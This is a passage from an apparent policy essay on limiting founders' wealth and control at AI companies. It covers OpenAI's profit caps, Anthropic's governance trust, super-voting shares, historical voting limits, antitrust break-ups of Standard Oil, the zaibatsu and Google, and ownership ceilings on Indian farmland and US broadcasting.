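The first reason is weak. The journalist Garrison Lovely points out in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* that the cap costs investors nothing if competition keeps profits below it. Investors who pushed to remove the cap presumably thought profits might reach it.

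The need for money is a better reason for removing the caps. OpenAI had negotiated caps investor by investor, so two stakes with the same claim on today's profits could have different maximums and could not trade on an exchange as one kind of share. Removing the caps reopened the possibility of a stock-market listing, which investors wanted, as The Information reported. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Investors in the last two funding rounds could also demand $26.6 billion back if OpenAI did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines, according to reports cited by Lovely.

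Luigi Zingales, a finance professor quoted in Obsolete, argued that a cap of 100 times the investment did not really restrict fundraising. That is probably true of the first round, but later investors had much lower caps. Mowshowitz makes the stronger objection that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors while holding existing investors to the limits they had accepted. Several classes of stock would have complicated a listing, but Meta and Alphabet each have more than one.

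### Who could have enforced it

The cap was a term in private contracts between investors and OpenAI's nonprofit. Investors gained from its removal. The nonprofit stood to lose, but its board approved the new terms unanimously. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it might update the arrangement as the world changed.

That left the attorneys general of Delaware and California to represent the public. Delaware's acts for the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". Lovely writes that both attorneys general had the power to block the restructuring but chose to negotiate. Both are elected, and OpenAI was a valuable employer. Lovely cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California, although Altman said he had told the state's attorney general that the company would not threaten to leave. The first commitment in California's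 memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state.

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo the conversion and remove Altman. On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland found after two hours that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, Fortune (2026) reported. The judge agreed and dismissed the case. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust, as Michigan Public (2026) notes. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder.

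A statutory cap would have been harder to remove, because a company and its investors cannot amend a statute by agreement. But it would still need an official willing to enforce it against a large employer that could relocate.

### Votes without ownership

OpenAI's founders capped profits and gave control to a board, whereas most technology founders have kept control through super-voting shares. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, owns a little over 13% of Meta's stock but has about 61% of its votes, because nearly all his shares carry ten votes each, while the public's shares carry one.

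If a founder owns a fraction e of a company in shares with k votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder's fraction of the votes is

v = ke / (ke + 1 − e).

If Zuckerberg holds 13.5% of Meta's equity in ten-vote shares and all other shares carry one vote, he has 61% of the votes. A founder whose shares carry k votes each has a majority if his stake exceeds 1/(k + 1) of the equity, which is 9.1% for ten-vote shares. Zuckerberg could therefore sell about a third of his stock and still win every vote that needs a simple majority.

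| | Part of the stock or profits | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | About 13% | About 61% of votes |
| Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Alphabet | About 11% | About 52% of votes |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX, before its 2026 share offering | About 42% | About 79% of votes |
| OpenAI Foundation, at the restructuring | 26% | Appoints every director |
| Anthropic's trust | None | Elects most directors |
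| Anthropic's founders, through one special share | None from that share | 50.1% of votes on general matters |

A tight value cap would end Zuckerberg's control under Meta's current rules. If Meta were worth $1.5 trillion, a $1 billion limit would leave him with less than 0.1% of the stock and less than 1% of the votes. But a company can change its rules. In 2016 Facebook planned to give shareholders two non-voting shares for each share they held. Zuckerberg could then have given away two-thirds of his stock without losing any votes, and could have kept a majority of the votes with about 3% of the company. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before the trial. Google had already issued non-voting shares in 2014, so Page and Brin can sell those and keep their votes.

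### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic separates voting power from financial interest through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's five trustees have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic describes their backgrounds as being in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but elects directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trust would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company went public, the trust has the general power to elect and remove a majority of the board.

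The same filing created a single share for a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. It has no right to profits either. Its voting percentage stays at 50.1% however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues, whereas a founder's voting percentage at Meta shrinks as the founder sells stock or the company issues more.

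Trustees and founders can therefore disagree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders would win. On his reading, they can overrule the trust if employees, who have limited voting power, side with them, and the trust would govern once enough founders had left.

The founders' share will never pay anyone a dollar, so an official applying a value cap could reasonably price it at zero, even though people pay for control. According to Obsolete, Mowshowitz has argued that control of OpenAI alone was worth 20% to 40% of the company. At 20%, control of Anthropic would have been worth about $220 billion at the offer price, and nobody could say how to divide that between the founders and the trust. California's voting presumption would have charged the founders for profits they had no right to receive.

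### Arguments for and against founder control

Supporters of founder control say it lets a company spend on projects that take many years to pay off. Meta's virtual-reality division has lost more than $70 billion since 2020. When Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds in 2022, a chief executive without such control might well have lost the job, but Zuckerberg's control let him continue. It is still debatable whether that was patience or an expensive mistake that nobody could stop.

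The economists Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that American companies with super-voting shares tended to be worth more than comparable companies when they listed, but that this advantage disappeared about six to nine years later. Founders may be especially useful while a business is young. Some companies therefore set an expiry date for their super-voting shares, after which every share has one vote. A government could require such an expiry date without limiting anyone's wealth.

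Supporters add that a protected founder of an AI company can delay a dangerous model or refuse a customer even if investors would object. They have in mind decisions like Anthropic's refusal to change its product for the Pentagon. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, makes a similar case for protecting long-term research, but warns that a small group's judgments about safety and access may shape the product for years.

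The value of this protection depends on the founder's intentions, because super-voting shares would equally protect a founder who wanted to release a dangerous model over the directors' objections. Even at Anthropic, whose structure is supposed to favor safety, Mowshowitz found that the filing played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and committed it to slowing down only if the whole industry did. An independent body that can stop a release, like OpenAI's safety committee, addresses the problem more directly, if its members are willing to use that power.

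### Giving the excess to a foundation

A founder over a wealth cap could give the excess to a foundation and run it. Suppose a founder owns 15% of a $100 billion company in ten-vote shares, which carry 64% of the votes. To meet a $1 billion cap, the founder transfers shares worth $14 billion to a foundation and becomes its chair. The founder personally keeps $1 billion and about 4% of the votes. The foundation has another 60%, and the founder decides how to cast them.

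The founder can no longer legally spend the foundation's money on personal luxuries such as a yacht. This arrangement might answer Robeyns's argument from unmet needs if the foundation spends the money well, but it would not answer her political argument, because the founder still controls the company and now also directs a large charitable budget.

Patagonia's founding family, the Chouinards, gave away almost all of the outdoor clothing company's value without a profit cap. A nonprofit holds 98% of the shares and receives the profits, while a trust holds the other 2% and all of the votes. Mowshowitz notes that Patagonia gives away much more of its profits than OpenAI does, but that the family still has full control.

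American tax law blocks the simplest version of this arrangement. Since 1969 it has generally barred a private foundation and its insiders, including its main donors and their families, from together holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock. A foundation that receives too much has five years to dispose of it, and one that refuses can eventually owe a tax of 200% of the excess. This is a working share cap with an attribution rule, but it does not cover every type of charitable vehicle. Patagonia's nonprofit falls outside it. So does the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, an ordinary company through which Zuckerberg and his wife do much of their giving, and Zuckerberg votes the Meta shares it holds.

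A cap on both wealth and power would need separate rules for which shares count toward each. Shares that a founder has irrevocably given to charity should not count toward the founder's wealth, or the founder would have to give up the same money twice. They should still count toward the founder's votes for as long as the founder can direct how the charity votes.

### Limits on votes

A share cap can also apply to votes alone, so that the owner keeps all of the money. The law has to specify whether the percentage is of all votes or only of those cast. If Zuckerberg could cast no more than 10% of all Meta's votes and his other votes went unused, he would cast 10 out of every 49 votes, or about 20%. Limiting him to 10% of the votes cast would require limiting him to 4.3% of all Meta's votes.

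Early American companies often limited the voting power of large shareholders. The 1791 charter of the first Bank of the United States gave them fewer votes per share and capped any shareholder at 30 votes.

| Shares owned | Votes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 30 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 |
| 200 | 30 |
| 2,000 | 30 |

Investors could get around this scale by registering shares in other people's names. A single investor with 200 shares had 30 votes, but the same shares split among 100 names carried 100 votes. When the second national bank began selling shares in 1816 with the same limit, investors in Baltimore registered shares under thousands of other people's names. The charters had no attribution rule strong enough to prevent this. As companies grew and needed more capital from large investors, most states and companies moved to one vote per share during the nineteenth century. Delaware,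 where most large AI developers are incorporated, still lets a company limit its shareholders' votes, and its supreme court upheld a railroad's sliding scale in 1977.

Volkswagen's limit worked for much longer. When West Germany privatized the carmaker in 1960, a special law prevented any shareholder from casting more than 20% of the votes, however many shares they owned. Germany banned voting limits at other listed companies in 1998 but kept this one. In October 2007 the European Court of Justice ruled that the limit illegally restricted the free movement of capital because it discouraged investors from other countries. Germany repealed it the next year. Porsche already owned about 31% of the voting shares and had passed 50% by January 2009. The Porsche and Piëch families' holding company now has about 53% of Volkswagen's votes with 32% of its capital.

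The limit had therefore been preventing someone from taking control, and in 47 years enforcing it never required a valuation. An EU country that imposed a similar limit on AI companies would have to persuade the same court that public safety justified it.

A voting limit without exceptions would also abolish the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint directors and the Anthropic trust's power to elect most of Anthropic's directors. A legislature could exempt bodies whose members have no financial interest, but founders would then have a reason to set up such bodies and fill them with friends.

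Spreading votes among many shareholders would not disperse control of the company either. When no shareholder has more than a few percent, executives usually have more freedom, because many owners must act together to remove them. Altman received no shares of his own in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, so neither a wealth cap nor a voting limit would have reduced his influence there.

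## Breaking up companies: Standard Oil, Japan's zaibatsu and Google

Caps on wealth or votes restrict a company's owners, while antitrust law acts on the company itself. A court can order the company to sell one of its businesses (divestiture) or to give its shareholders separate shares in each part. The amount owners lose has varied widely. The American oil company Standard Oil was broken up in 1911, and Japan's zaibatsu (industrial groups that families owned through holding companies) were broken up after 1945. Google has so far avoided a break-up.

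| | Standard Oil | The zaibatsu | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authorities wanted to split | One holding company and its subsidiaries | Families from their companies, and some companies into parts | The Chrome browser and an advertising exchange from the rest |
| Who set a price | Nobody | Government commissions | Nobody, because no sale took place |
| Time taken | Five years from lawsuit to share distribution | About six years | Over six years since the first lawsuit, with no split |
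| What the owners held afterwards | The same fraction of every part | Bonds that inflation made nearly worthless | Everything |

### Standard Oil's shareholders

In 1906 the US government sued Standard Oil, which then refined most of the country's oil, under the Sherman Act, an 1890 law against monopolies. The Supreme Court upheld an order to dissolve the company on 15 May 1911. The parent, Standard Oil of New Jersey, had six months to distribute its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings. For example, the parent had 983,383 shares outstanding and owned nearly all of the 10,000 shares in Standard Oil of Indiana, so the owner of 100 New Jersey shares received about one Indiana share.

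This method required no valuation and no buyers. It also took nothing from the owners. John D. Rockefeller, the founder, had about 244,500 New Jersey shares, or 24.9% of the company. At $650 a share, roughly the price in 1911, the company was worth $639 million and his stake $159 million. After the split he owned 24.9% of what New Jersey had owned, now in 34 separate companies. If the parts had values V₁ to V₃₄, his holding was worth

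0.249 × (V₁ + V₂ + … + V₃₄),

which is still $159 million as long as the parts add up to the old whole. Within a year they were worth far more.

| Share price | January 1912 | October 1912 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil of New Jersey | $360 | $595 | 65% |
| Standard Oil of New York | $260 | $580 | 123% |
| Standard Oil of Indiana | $3,500 | $9,500 | 171% |

Estimates of Rockefeller's total fortune rise from about $300 million in 1911 to $900 million in 1913. Part of the increase came from car sales, which were pushing up demand for gasoline. But the break-up also let investors, who had been undervaluing the subsidiaries' profits, see their separate accounts for the first time.

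The companies were slow to compete because the same people owned all of them. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition agency, investigated gasoline prices in 1915, it found that the Standard companies still kept to separate territories. It blamed their common shareholders and suggested a law against common ownership in some cases. Even in 1929, Rockefeller's son could force out the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana with the help of family holdings of about 15%.

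Separate managers did eventually make different decisions. Before the break-up, headquarters in New York had refused to pay for a new process that got more gasoline out of each barrel of crude. Standard Oil of Indiana's directors approved it after the break-up, and other refiners paid to use it. The largest successors stayed apart for most of a century, until the New Jersey and New York companies merged as ExxonMobil in 1999.

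### How the occupation dissolved the zaibatsu

When Japan surrendered in 1945, the four largest zaibatsu (Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda) controlled about a quarter of the capital of all Japanese companies. In each group, a family owned a holding company that controlled a bank, a trading house, mines and factories. The American occupation authorities blamed the groups for supporting the war and set out to take the families' wealth as well as their control of the companies.

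Under a plan the authorities approved in November 1945, a liquidation commission took shares with a face value of about ¥7.6 billion from 83 holding companies and 56 members of ten families. Including shares the state had acquired in other ways, the total to be resold was roughly ¥18 billion, around two-fifths of all corporate stock in Japan. The authorities also removed more than 1,500 senior executives.

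The stock exchange was closed from August 1945 to May 1949, so officials priced these shares using companies' assets and earnings and informal dealers' quotes. Their errors hardly mattered to the families, because the plan compensated them in ten-year government bonds that they could not sell, and wholesale prices rose almost thirteenfold between 1946 and 1949. By 1949, ¥100 of bonds was worth only about ¥8 at 1946 prices. If officials had paid twice as much for the shares, the family would have had bonds worth about ¥16.

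The government also imposed a one-time tax on wealth held on 3 March 1946. The rate rose through 14 bands, from 25% just above ¥100,000 to 90% above ¥15 million. Someone with ¥100 million owed about ¥88.6 million and kept ¥11.4 million. If they held that in bonds, inflation cut its purchasing power to about ¥900,000 by 1949, less than 1% of the original fortune.

Officials used blunt methods to measure wealth on that date. In February 1946 the government froze bank deposits and made people exchange old banknotes, which exposed hidden cash just before the assessment. Officials valued land and houses by multiplying existing rental values by fixed factors. Owners could pay the tax in shares or land, and the state resold the shares together with those from the zaibatsu.

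Employees had the first chance to buy, and one person could generally buy no more than 1% of a company. This cap worked when the shares were sold. By early 1950 individuals owned about 69% of listed shares.

### Why the groups came back without the families

The zaibatsu companies regrouped within a few years. A 1947 law banned holding companies and limited companies' ownership of one another's shares, but the government relaxed the limits on share ownership in 1949 and 1953. In 1952 a speculator bought about a third of a Mitsubishi property company, and other Mitsubishi companies bought him out to protect it. Companies in the old groups increasingly held small stakes in one another to defend against outsiders.

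Small stakes can add up to control. If each of 20 companies owns 1.5% of every other, friendly shareholders hold 19 × 1.5% = 28.5% of each company's stock, although none of them owns more than 1.5%. A 10% share cap would not catch this arrangement unless its attribution rule treated the group as one owner.

The authorities also planned to divide large operating companies. They listed 325 for possible action in early 1948, but American priorities were shifting from reform to rebuilding Japan as an ally against communism, and they split only 11. Several of those reunited. The three parts of Mitsubishi's heavy-industry company merged in 1964, and the two main parts of Japan's largest steelmaker merged in 1970. The families never regained control. The outcome was almost the opposite of Standard Oil's breakup, after which the company stayed divided and its owner kept his fortune.

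Military occupation made the confiscation possible. The zaibatsu families could not vote the authorities out or challenge them in an independent court, and exchange controls kept their money in the country. War damage and inflation had already ruined much of what they owned. Their remaining mines and shipyards, unlike model weights, could not be moved abroad. A democratic government enforcing a cap in peacetime would have none of these advantages except perhaps exchange controls, which would be extremely unpopular.

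### The search case against Google

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 for paying Apple, phone makers and others to make Google their default search engine. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used these deals to illegally maintain a monopoly. The department then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and later its Android phone software if weaker measures failed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief, in Google Search Antitrust* (2025), he refused both requests on 2 September 2025 and banned exclusive contracts instead. Google also had to share some search data with rivals, but it could keep paying to be the default.

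Judge Mehta declined to order Google to sell Chrome, although nearly 40% of Google's American searches go through the browser, by an estimate that Michigan Public cites. The law firm Hughes Hubbard explains that the government had to show a significant causal connection between Chrome and the monopoly, and that a sale was necessary to repair the harm. Mehta found that it had shown neither. Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal contracts, and he could not attribute enough of Google's dominance to those contracts. He also called a sale "incredibly messy and highly risky."

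His other reason was that chatbots had started to compete with search since the lawsuit began. "GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote, as quoted by the legal news service MLex. He was reluctant to redesign a market that might already be changing on its own.

In *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, the antitrust scholar Melamed (2025) thinks Mehta was right not to order a break-up. The Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Responds to Google Search Remedies Decision* argues that leaving so much power in one company's hands is riskier. The think tank ITIF (2025) predicted that the same strict standard would defeat the other break-up cases, and so far it has been right. Antitrust also differs from a cap in its causation test. A court will break up an AI developer only if the developer broke the law and the asset in question helped it do so, whereas a company that exceeds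 a cap has to shrink however it grew.

Selling Chrome would barely have reduced the founders' wealth. The AI company Perplexity offered $34.5 billion for it in August 2025. If Google had been forced to accept when Chrome was worth $50 billion, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together owned about 11% of the parent company, Alphabet, would have lost about $1.7 billion. That is 0.4% of the $452 billion at which Walczak valued their shares.

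### The advertising case

The Justice Department's second lawsuit against Google, filed in January 2023, concerned two products that website publishers use to sell advertising space. AdX is an exchange that auctions the space, and DFP is the software that decides which advertisement fills it. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized both markets and tied the products together. According to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026), the department wanted Google to sell AdX within a year, publish the code for DFP's final auction decision, and sell the rest of DFP if competition still did not appear.

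Brinkema rejected all three on 2 September 2026. Montoya (2026) gives her reasons in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, a critical account. She thought separation would be too complex and rules on conduct could do the same job. She accepted Google's argument that courts do not order divestiture for tying, and thought AI might disrupt this market too. She also faulted the government for not having a committed buyer.

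This last demand is hard for any government to meet. Interested companies testified that they could not commit until they had examined the business, which buyers normally do only once it is for sale. Google could have avoided the need for a buyer by giving shares in AdX to Alphabet's shareholders, as Standard Oil did with shares in its subsidiaries. But if the new company had copied Alphabet's share classes, Page and Brin would have had about 52% of the votes in both companies.

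For six years, Google must instead connect its products to rivals' on equal terms, share data, and stop its ad-buying tool from favoring its own exchange. The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief." Montoya objects that Google has a record of replacing each forbidden practice with a new one, so enforcement will depend on a court-appointed monitor. The European Commission shares that worry. In September 2025, it fined Google €2.95 billion for similar conduct, and it took the view that only selling part of the business would fix the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). Google refused to sell and has asked an EU court to annul the decision.

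### Meta and the appeals

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the agency in November 2025 because it had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly, given the competition from TikTok and YouTube. He therefore never had to decide whether to order Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC appealed in January 2026. American agencies have now failed in all three attempts to break up big technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

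None of this is final. In the search case, the Justice Department and a group of states filed their appeals in February 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). They want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding, arguing that it competed on the merits (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

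Google is also appealing in the advertising case. Publishers suing it for damages are fighting its attempt to delay their trial (Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*). In September the Justice Department left open the possibility of appealing the court's refusal to order a break-up. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google’s ad tech empire* estimated that a full appeal could take 18 to 30 months, which would delay the outcome until 2028 or 2029.

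### Proposals to separate cloud, chips and models

Congress could order a separation without proving that anyone had broken the law. It did so in 1933, when it gave American banks a year to choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities. J.P. Morgan kept the deposits, and some of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley. Partners of the old bank supplied most of the new firm's capital by buying non-voting shares, so even here ownership was separated less fully than control.

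*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) proposes a similar law for cloud computing, the business of renting out computers in data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have two-thirds of this market and operate about six in ten of the world's AI data centres. They also compete with the AI developers who rent their computers, and invest in some of those developers. A cloud company could favour its own models when chips are scarce, or use a rival's bills to work out how fast the rival is growing.

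The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several options for Congress, including keeping cloud companies out of the market for AI models, making the technology giants give up their cloud businesses entirely, and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers. If owning shares counted as taking part in the market, keeping cloud companies out would force Microsoft to sell its 27% of OpenAI and Amazon to sell its stake in Anthropic. A ban on investment by chip designers would affect Nvidia, which has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

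These rules closely resemble a share cap set at or near zero for certain owners. Officials would also have to classify the businesses. The rules would not limit how much of any one layer a company could own, so a separate cloud company could still own most of the world's AI chips.

### Dividing a company that shares everything

Standard Oil was already a collection of companies with their own refineries, staff and accounts before it was broken up. But Google runs search, office software and cloud services in the same data centres and often with the same model. To split off its model business, a court would have to deal with each shared asset separately.

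A breakup order usually starts with a list of the assets to be transferred. The Department of Justice's draft judgment for AdX, Google's ad exchange, assigned the buyer the exchange's customer contracts, records, advertising-targeting data and, if the buyer wanted it, past bidding data. It also assigned the buyer everything else "reasonably necessary" to run the exchange, and left disputes about that phrase to a trustee.

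The model is the easiest thing to divide, because both companies can have a copy. The court must decide what the old company may do with its copy. If it may retrain and sell it, the separation adds a competitor but leaves the old company in the market. If it may use the model only inside its own products, somebody has to check that it complies, and the copy will soon be out of date. A continuing licence would tie the companies together again, as it did with TikTok.

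Data centres cannot be copied, so a breakup has to divide them among the new companies. When the American telephone monopoly AT&T broke up in 1984, shared buildings and equipment generally went to whichever side used them most, and the other side could lease space for a while. Suppose Google has a million AI chips, with 400,000 serving cloud customers, 350,000 running search and other products, and 250,000 training and running models for sale. If every building mixes the three uses in these proportions, the AT&T rule would give every building to the cloud company. The model company would need a long lease on 250,000 chips, and the court would have to supervise the rent and decide who gets new chips first.

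Courts cannot assign staff to the new company, because employees may quit. They can order the old company to release employees from contracts that discourage leaving, to let those who leave keep their unvested shares, and not to rehire them for a year or two. Employees' choices about where to work can matter a lot. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was reinstated within days.

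The new company also needs money. A model business that spends $20 billion a year and earns $8 billion relies on the rest of its group for the other $12 billion. To give it three years to find its own investors, the court would have to order the parent to transfer $36 billion along with the model. A smaller sum might force the business to close, and a larger one would shift wealth from the parent's shareholders to the new company's, unless they are the same people. Distributing shares avoids pricing the model, but it still requires a forecast of the model's costs and revenue.

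Witnesses in the advertising case estimated that it would take 18 months to build tools for moving data and two years to publish a single piece of auction code. Sanders's bill allows 90 days for a separation, which looks far too short by comparison.

### The efficiency objection

A company that does everything itself can coordinate better and avoids paying another company's profit margin. Marciniak (2026) grants in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that integration can lower the costs of doing business and give customers a coherent service, although it also makes switching hard for them.

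Suppose running a model costs 20 cents per task, and at a price of P cents customers buy 100 − P million tasks a day. An integrated monopoly earns (P − 20)(100 − P), so its profit is highest at a price of 60 cents. If a court splits it into a cloud monopoly and a model monopoly, each adds its own margin.

| | Price of computing per task | Price to customers | Tasks sold per day | Total profit per day |
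|---|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated company | 20 cents (cost) | 60 cents | 40 million | $16 million |
| Separate cloud and model monopolies | 60 cents | 80 cents | 20 million | $12 million |
| Separate model monopoly, competing clouds | 20 cents | 60 cents | 40 million | $16 million |

Splitting one monopoly into a cloud monopoly and a model monopoly makes everyone worse off, including customers. The damage disappears if the model company can choose among cloud companies that compete hard enough to charge little more than their costs. If model companies also competed, the price would fall toward 20 cents. A break-up by layer therefore works best where each layer already has several strong competitors. If a layer has only one strong company, a court would do better to split that company into rivals.

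### National security

Opponents also fear that smaller American companies would lose ground to China. The US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, made a similar argument in 1981, when he urged the Justice Department to drop its case against AT&T because the military relied on the company's unified network. The break-up went ahead, and AT&T and its former subsidiaries planned emergency communications through a joint organization.

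In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) concedes that large companies spend more on research and can compete more effectively abroad. But he argues that their research tends to improve existing products, while smaller companies are more likely to try something new. He thinks the United States could be caught off guard if its several giants all build ever-larger language models, citing China's cheap, capable DeepSeek models as a warning. Ramzanali adds that dependence on a few cloud companies is a security risk, since their failures have grounded flights and stopped government services.

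These replies are stronger for the cloud than for the largest training runs. If a leading model needs 500,000 chips in one coordinated system, neither of two companies with 250,000 each can train it alone. They could rent capacity from a third company, but the project would then depend on contracts that the original company didn't need. A split also gives both companies the same model weights, so foreign spies have two targets, and the smaller company may have weaker security.

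Governments can spread technology without breaking up the company that owns it. Corrigan describes a 1956 settlement that kept AT&T intact but required it to license more than 7,800 patents for free and stay out of other industries. Economists found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. The settlement worked partly because patents publicly explain an invention. An AI developer's most valuable methods are usually secret, so a court would have to order the company to disclose them, and foreign competitors could learn from them too.

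## Percentage ceilings on farmland, broadcasting and radio spectrum

A ceiling on quantity applies to everyone in advance, unlike a break-up order, and officials can enforce it by counting. India limited how many acres of farmland a family could own. The United States limited how much of the national television audience one company could reach and how much of the mobile airwaves it could hold. None of these limits required officials to put a price on the asset. But India redistributed less than 2% of its farmland, and the Federal Communications Commission, which enforced both American limits, eventually voted to end them.

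### India's limits on farmland

India's first five-year plan endorsed a ceiling on farmland in 1952, but the states had to write the laws, and most took until about 1960. Landowners used the delay to move land out of their own names. Many early laws limited what each person could own, not each family, so an owner could give fields to sons, brothers and cousins and go on farming them. Other owners registered land in the name of a servant or tenant who never took possession of it. Indians call this a *benami* holding (Persian for "without a name").

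The first limits were also generous. In Andhra Pradesh they ranged from 27 acres of the best land to 312 acres of the worst. Many states exempted orchards, plantations, cattle farms and farms that officials considered efficient, which gave owners a reason to plant trees to qualify for an exemption. By the end of 1970 the states had redistributed only about 0.3% of India's cultivated land, and Bihar had not declared a single acre surplus.

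In 1972 the states agreed on tighter guidelines. A family of five could keep 10 to 18 acres of irrigated land that grew two crops a year, 27 acres that grew one, or 54 acres of dry land. The guidelines applied retroactively from January 1971 to catch last-minute transfers. They removed many exemptions but kept those for tea, coffee and rubber plantations and for some religious trusts.

Suppose a couple owned 100 acres of the best land in a state with an 18-acre limit. Each adult son counted as a separate family, so with three adult sons they could legally keep 4 × 18 = 72 acres. They could put the other 28 acres in the names of two servants. If they persuaded a village official to record the land as dry, their combined limit would rise to 216 acres and they wouldn't need the servants. The number of acres a family could keep therefore depended on a judgment about water that a local official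 could change.

By the early 2000s the states had declared about 7.3 million acres surplus and distributed about 5.4 million of those to some 5.6 million households, roughly an acre each. Lawsuits held up much of the rest, and some of it was unfit for farming. Parliament did not ban benami holdings until 1988, and the government had no working procedure for confiscating them until the law was amended in 2016.

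West Bengal did much better. Between 1967 and 1970 its officials held local hearings at which sharecroppers testified about whose land they really farmed, and the state took over roughly a million acres. West Bengal has under 5% of India's farmland but accounts for about a fifth of all the land the country has redistributed. The sharecroppers knew who collected the harvest, even if the land register listed another owner. Officials enforcing a cap on compute could similarly ask a data centre's technicians whose instructions they follow.

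### What economists found

Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess compared 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992 in *Land Reform, Poverty Reduction, and Growth* (2000). Land reform as a whole reduced rural poverty, but the gains came from strengthening tenants' rights and abolishing the landlords' intermediaries. Ceilings on landholdings had no detectable effect, which is unsurprising because so little land changed hands.

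The ceilings may still have lowered farm productivity. In a 2007 review of the evidence, Maitreesh Ghatak and Sanchari Roy found that land reform laws were associated with lower productivity, mainly because of the ceilings. Even a law that owners evade can lower productivity if they split up farms to evade it or stop investing in land they might lose. But the finding comes from comparing states, and states that passed more ceiling laws may have differed in other ways.

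A ceiling that officials enforce can do more economic harm than one they don't. In 1988, the Philippines imposed a five-hectare limit on farmland, gave the excess to landless people and smallholders, and restricted them from selling it. Tasso Adamopoulos and Diego Restuccia (2020), in *Land Reform and Productivity*, used a model based on farm data to estimate that the reform cut average farm size by 34% and agricultural productivity by 17%. They estimated that the losses would have been about a third as large if owners had sold the excess on the market. A government that forces AI companies to give up chips would also have to choose between redistributing the chips and letting the companies sell them. Letting them sell to whoever can use the chips best would probably waste less.

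### The American limit on television stations

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, first limited television ownership in 1941. It loosened the limit at almost every revision, according to *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission’s Rules* (2026), its draft order to end the limit.

| Year | Most that one company could own |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 3 stations |
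| 1944 | 5 stations |
| 1954 | 7 stations |
| 1985 | 12 stations, reaching 25% of households |
| 1996 | Any number of stations, reaching 35% of households |
| 2004 | Any number of stations, reaching 39% of households |

The 39% figure was a compromise. The FCC had tried to raise the limit to 45% in 2003, and Congress settled on a number just high enough for Viacom and News Corp to keep all their stations.

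To calculate a company's reach, the FCC adds up the households with televisions in every local market where the company has a station, whether or not they watch it, then divides by the national total. A second station in the same market doesn't increase the company's reach. The FCC makes the calculation only when a company acquires a licence, so a company whose markets grow doesn't have to sell anything.

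The FCC also gave a discount for stations on ultra-high frequencies (UHF). In 1985 these stations had weaker signals than those on lower frequencies, so the FCC counted only half of the households in their markets toward the cap. A company with only UHF stations could therefore reach 78% of the country's households and stay within a 39% cap. The reason for the discount disappeared in 2009, when full-power stations finished switching to digital broadcasting, which works at least as well on UHF. The FCC abolished the discount in 2016 and restored it in 2017, reasoning in its *National Television Multiple Ownership Rule* that it could not consider the discount separately from the cap.

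### Running a station without owning it

A broadcaster can also control a station that another company owns. It can sell the station's advertising under a joint sales agreement, and supply the news, the equipment and much of the staff under a shared services agreement. The owner keeps the licence and collects a share of the income.

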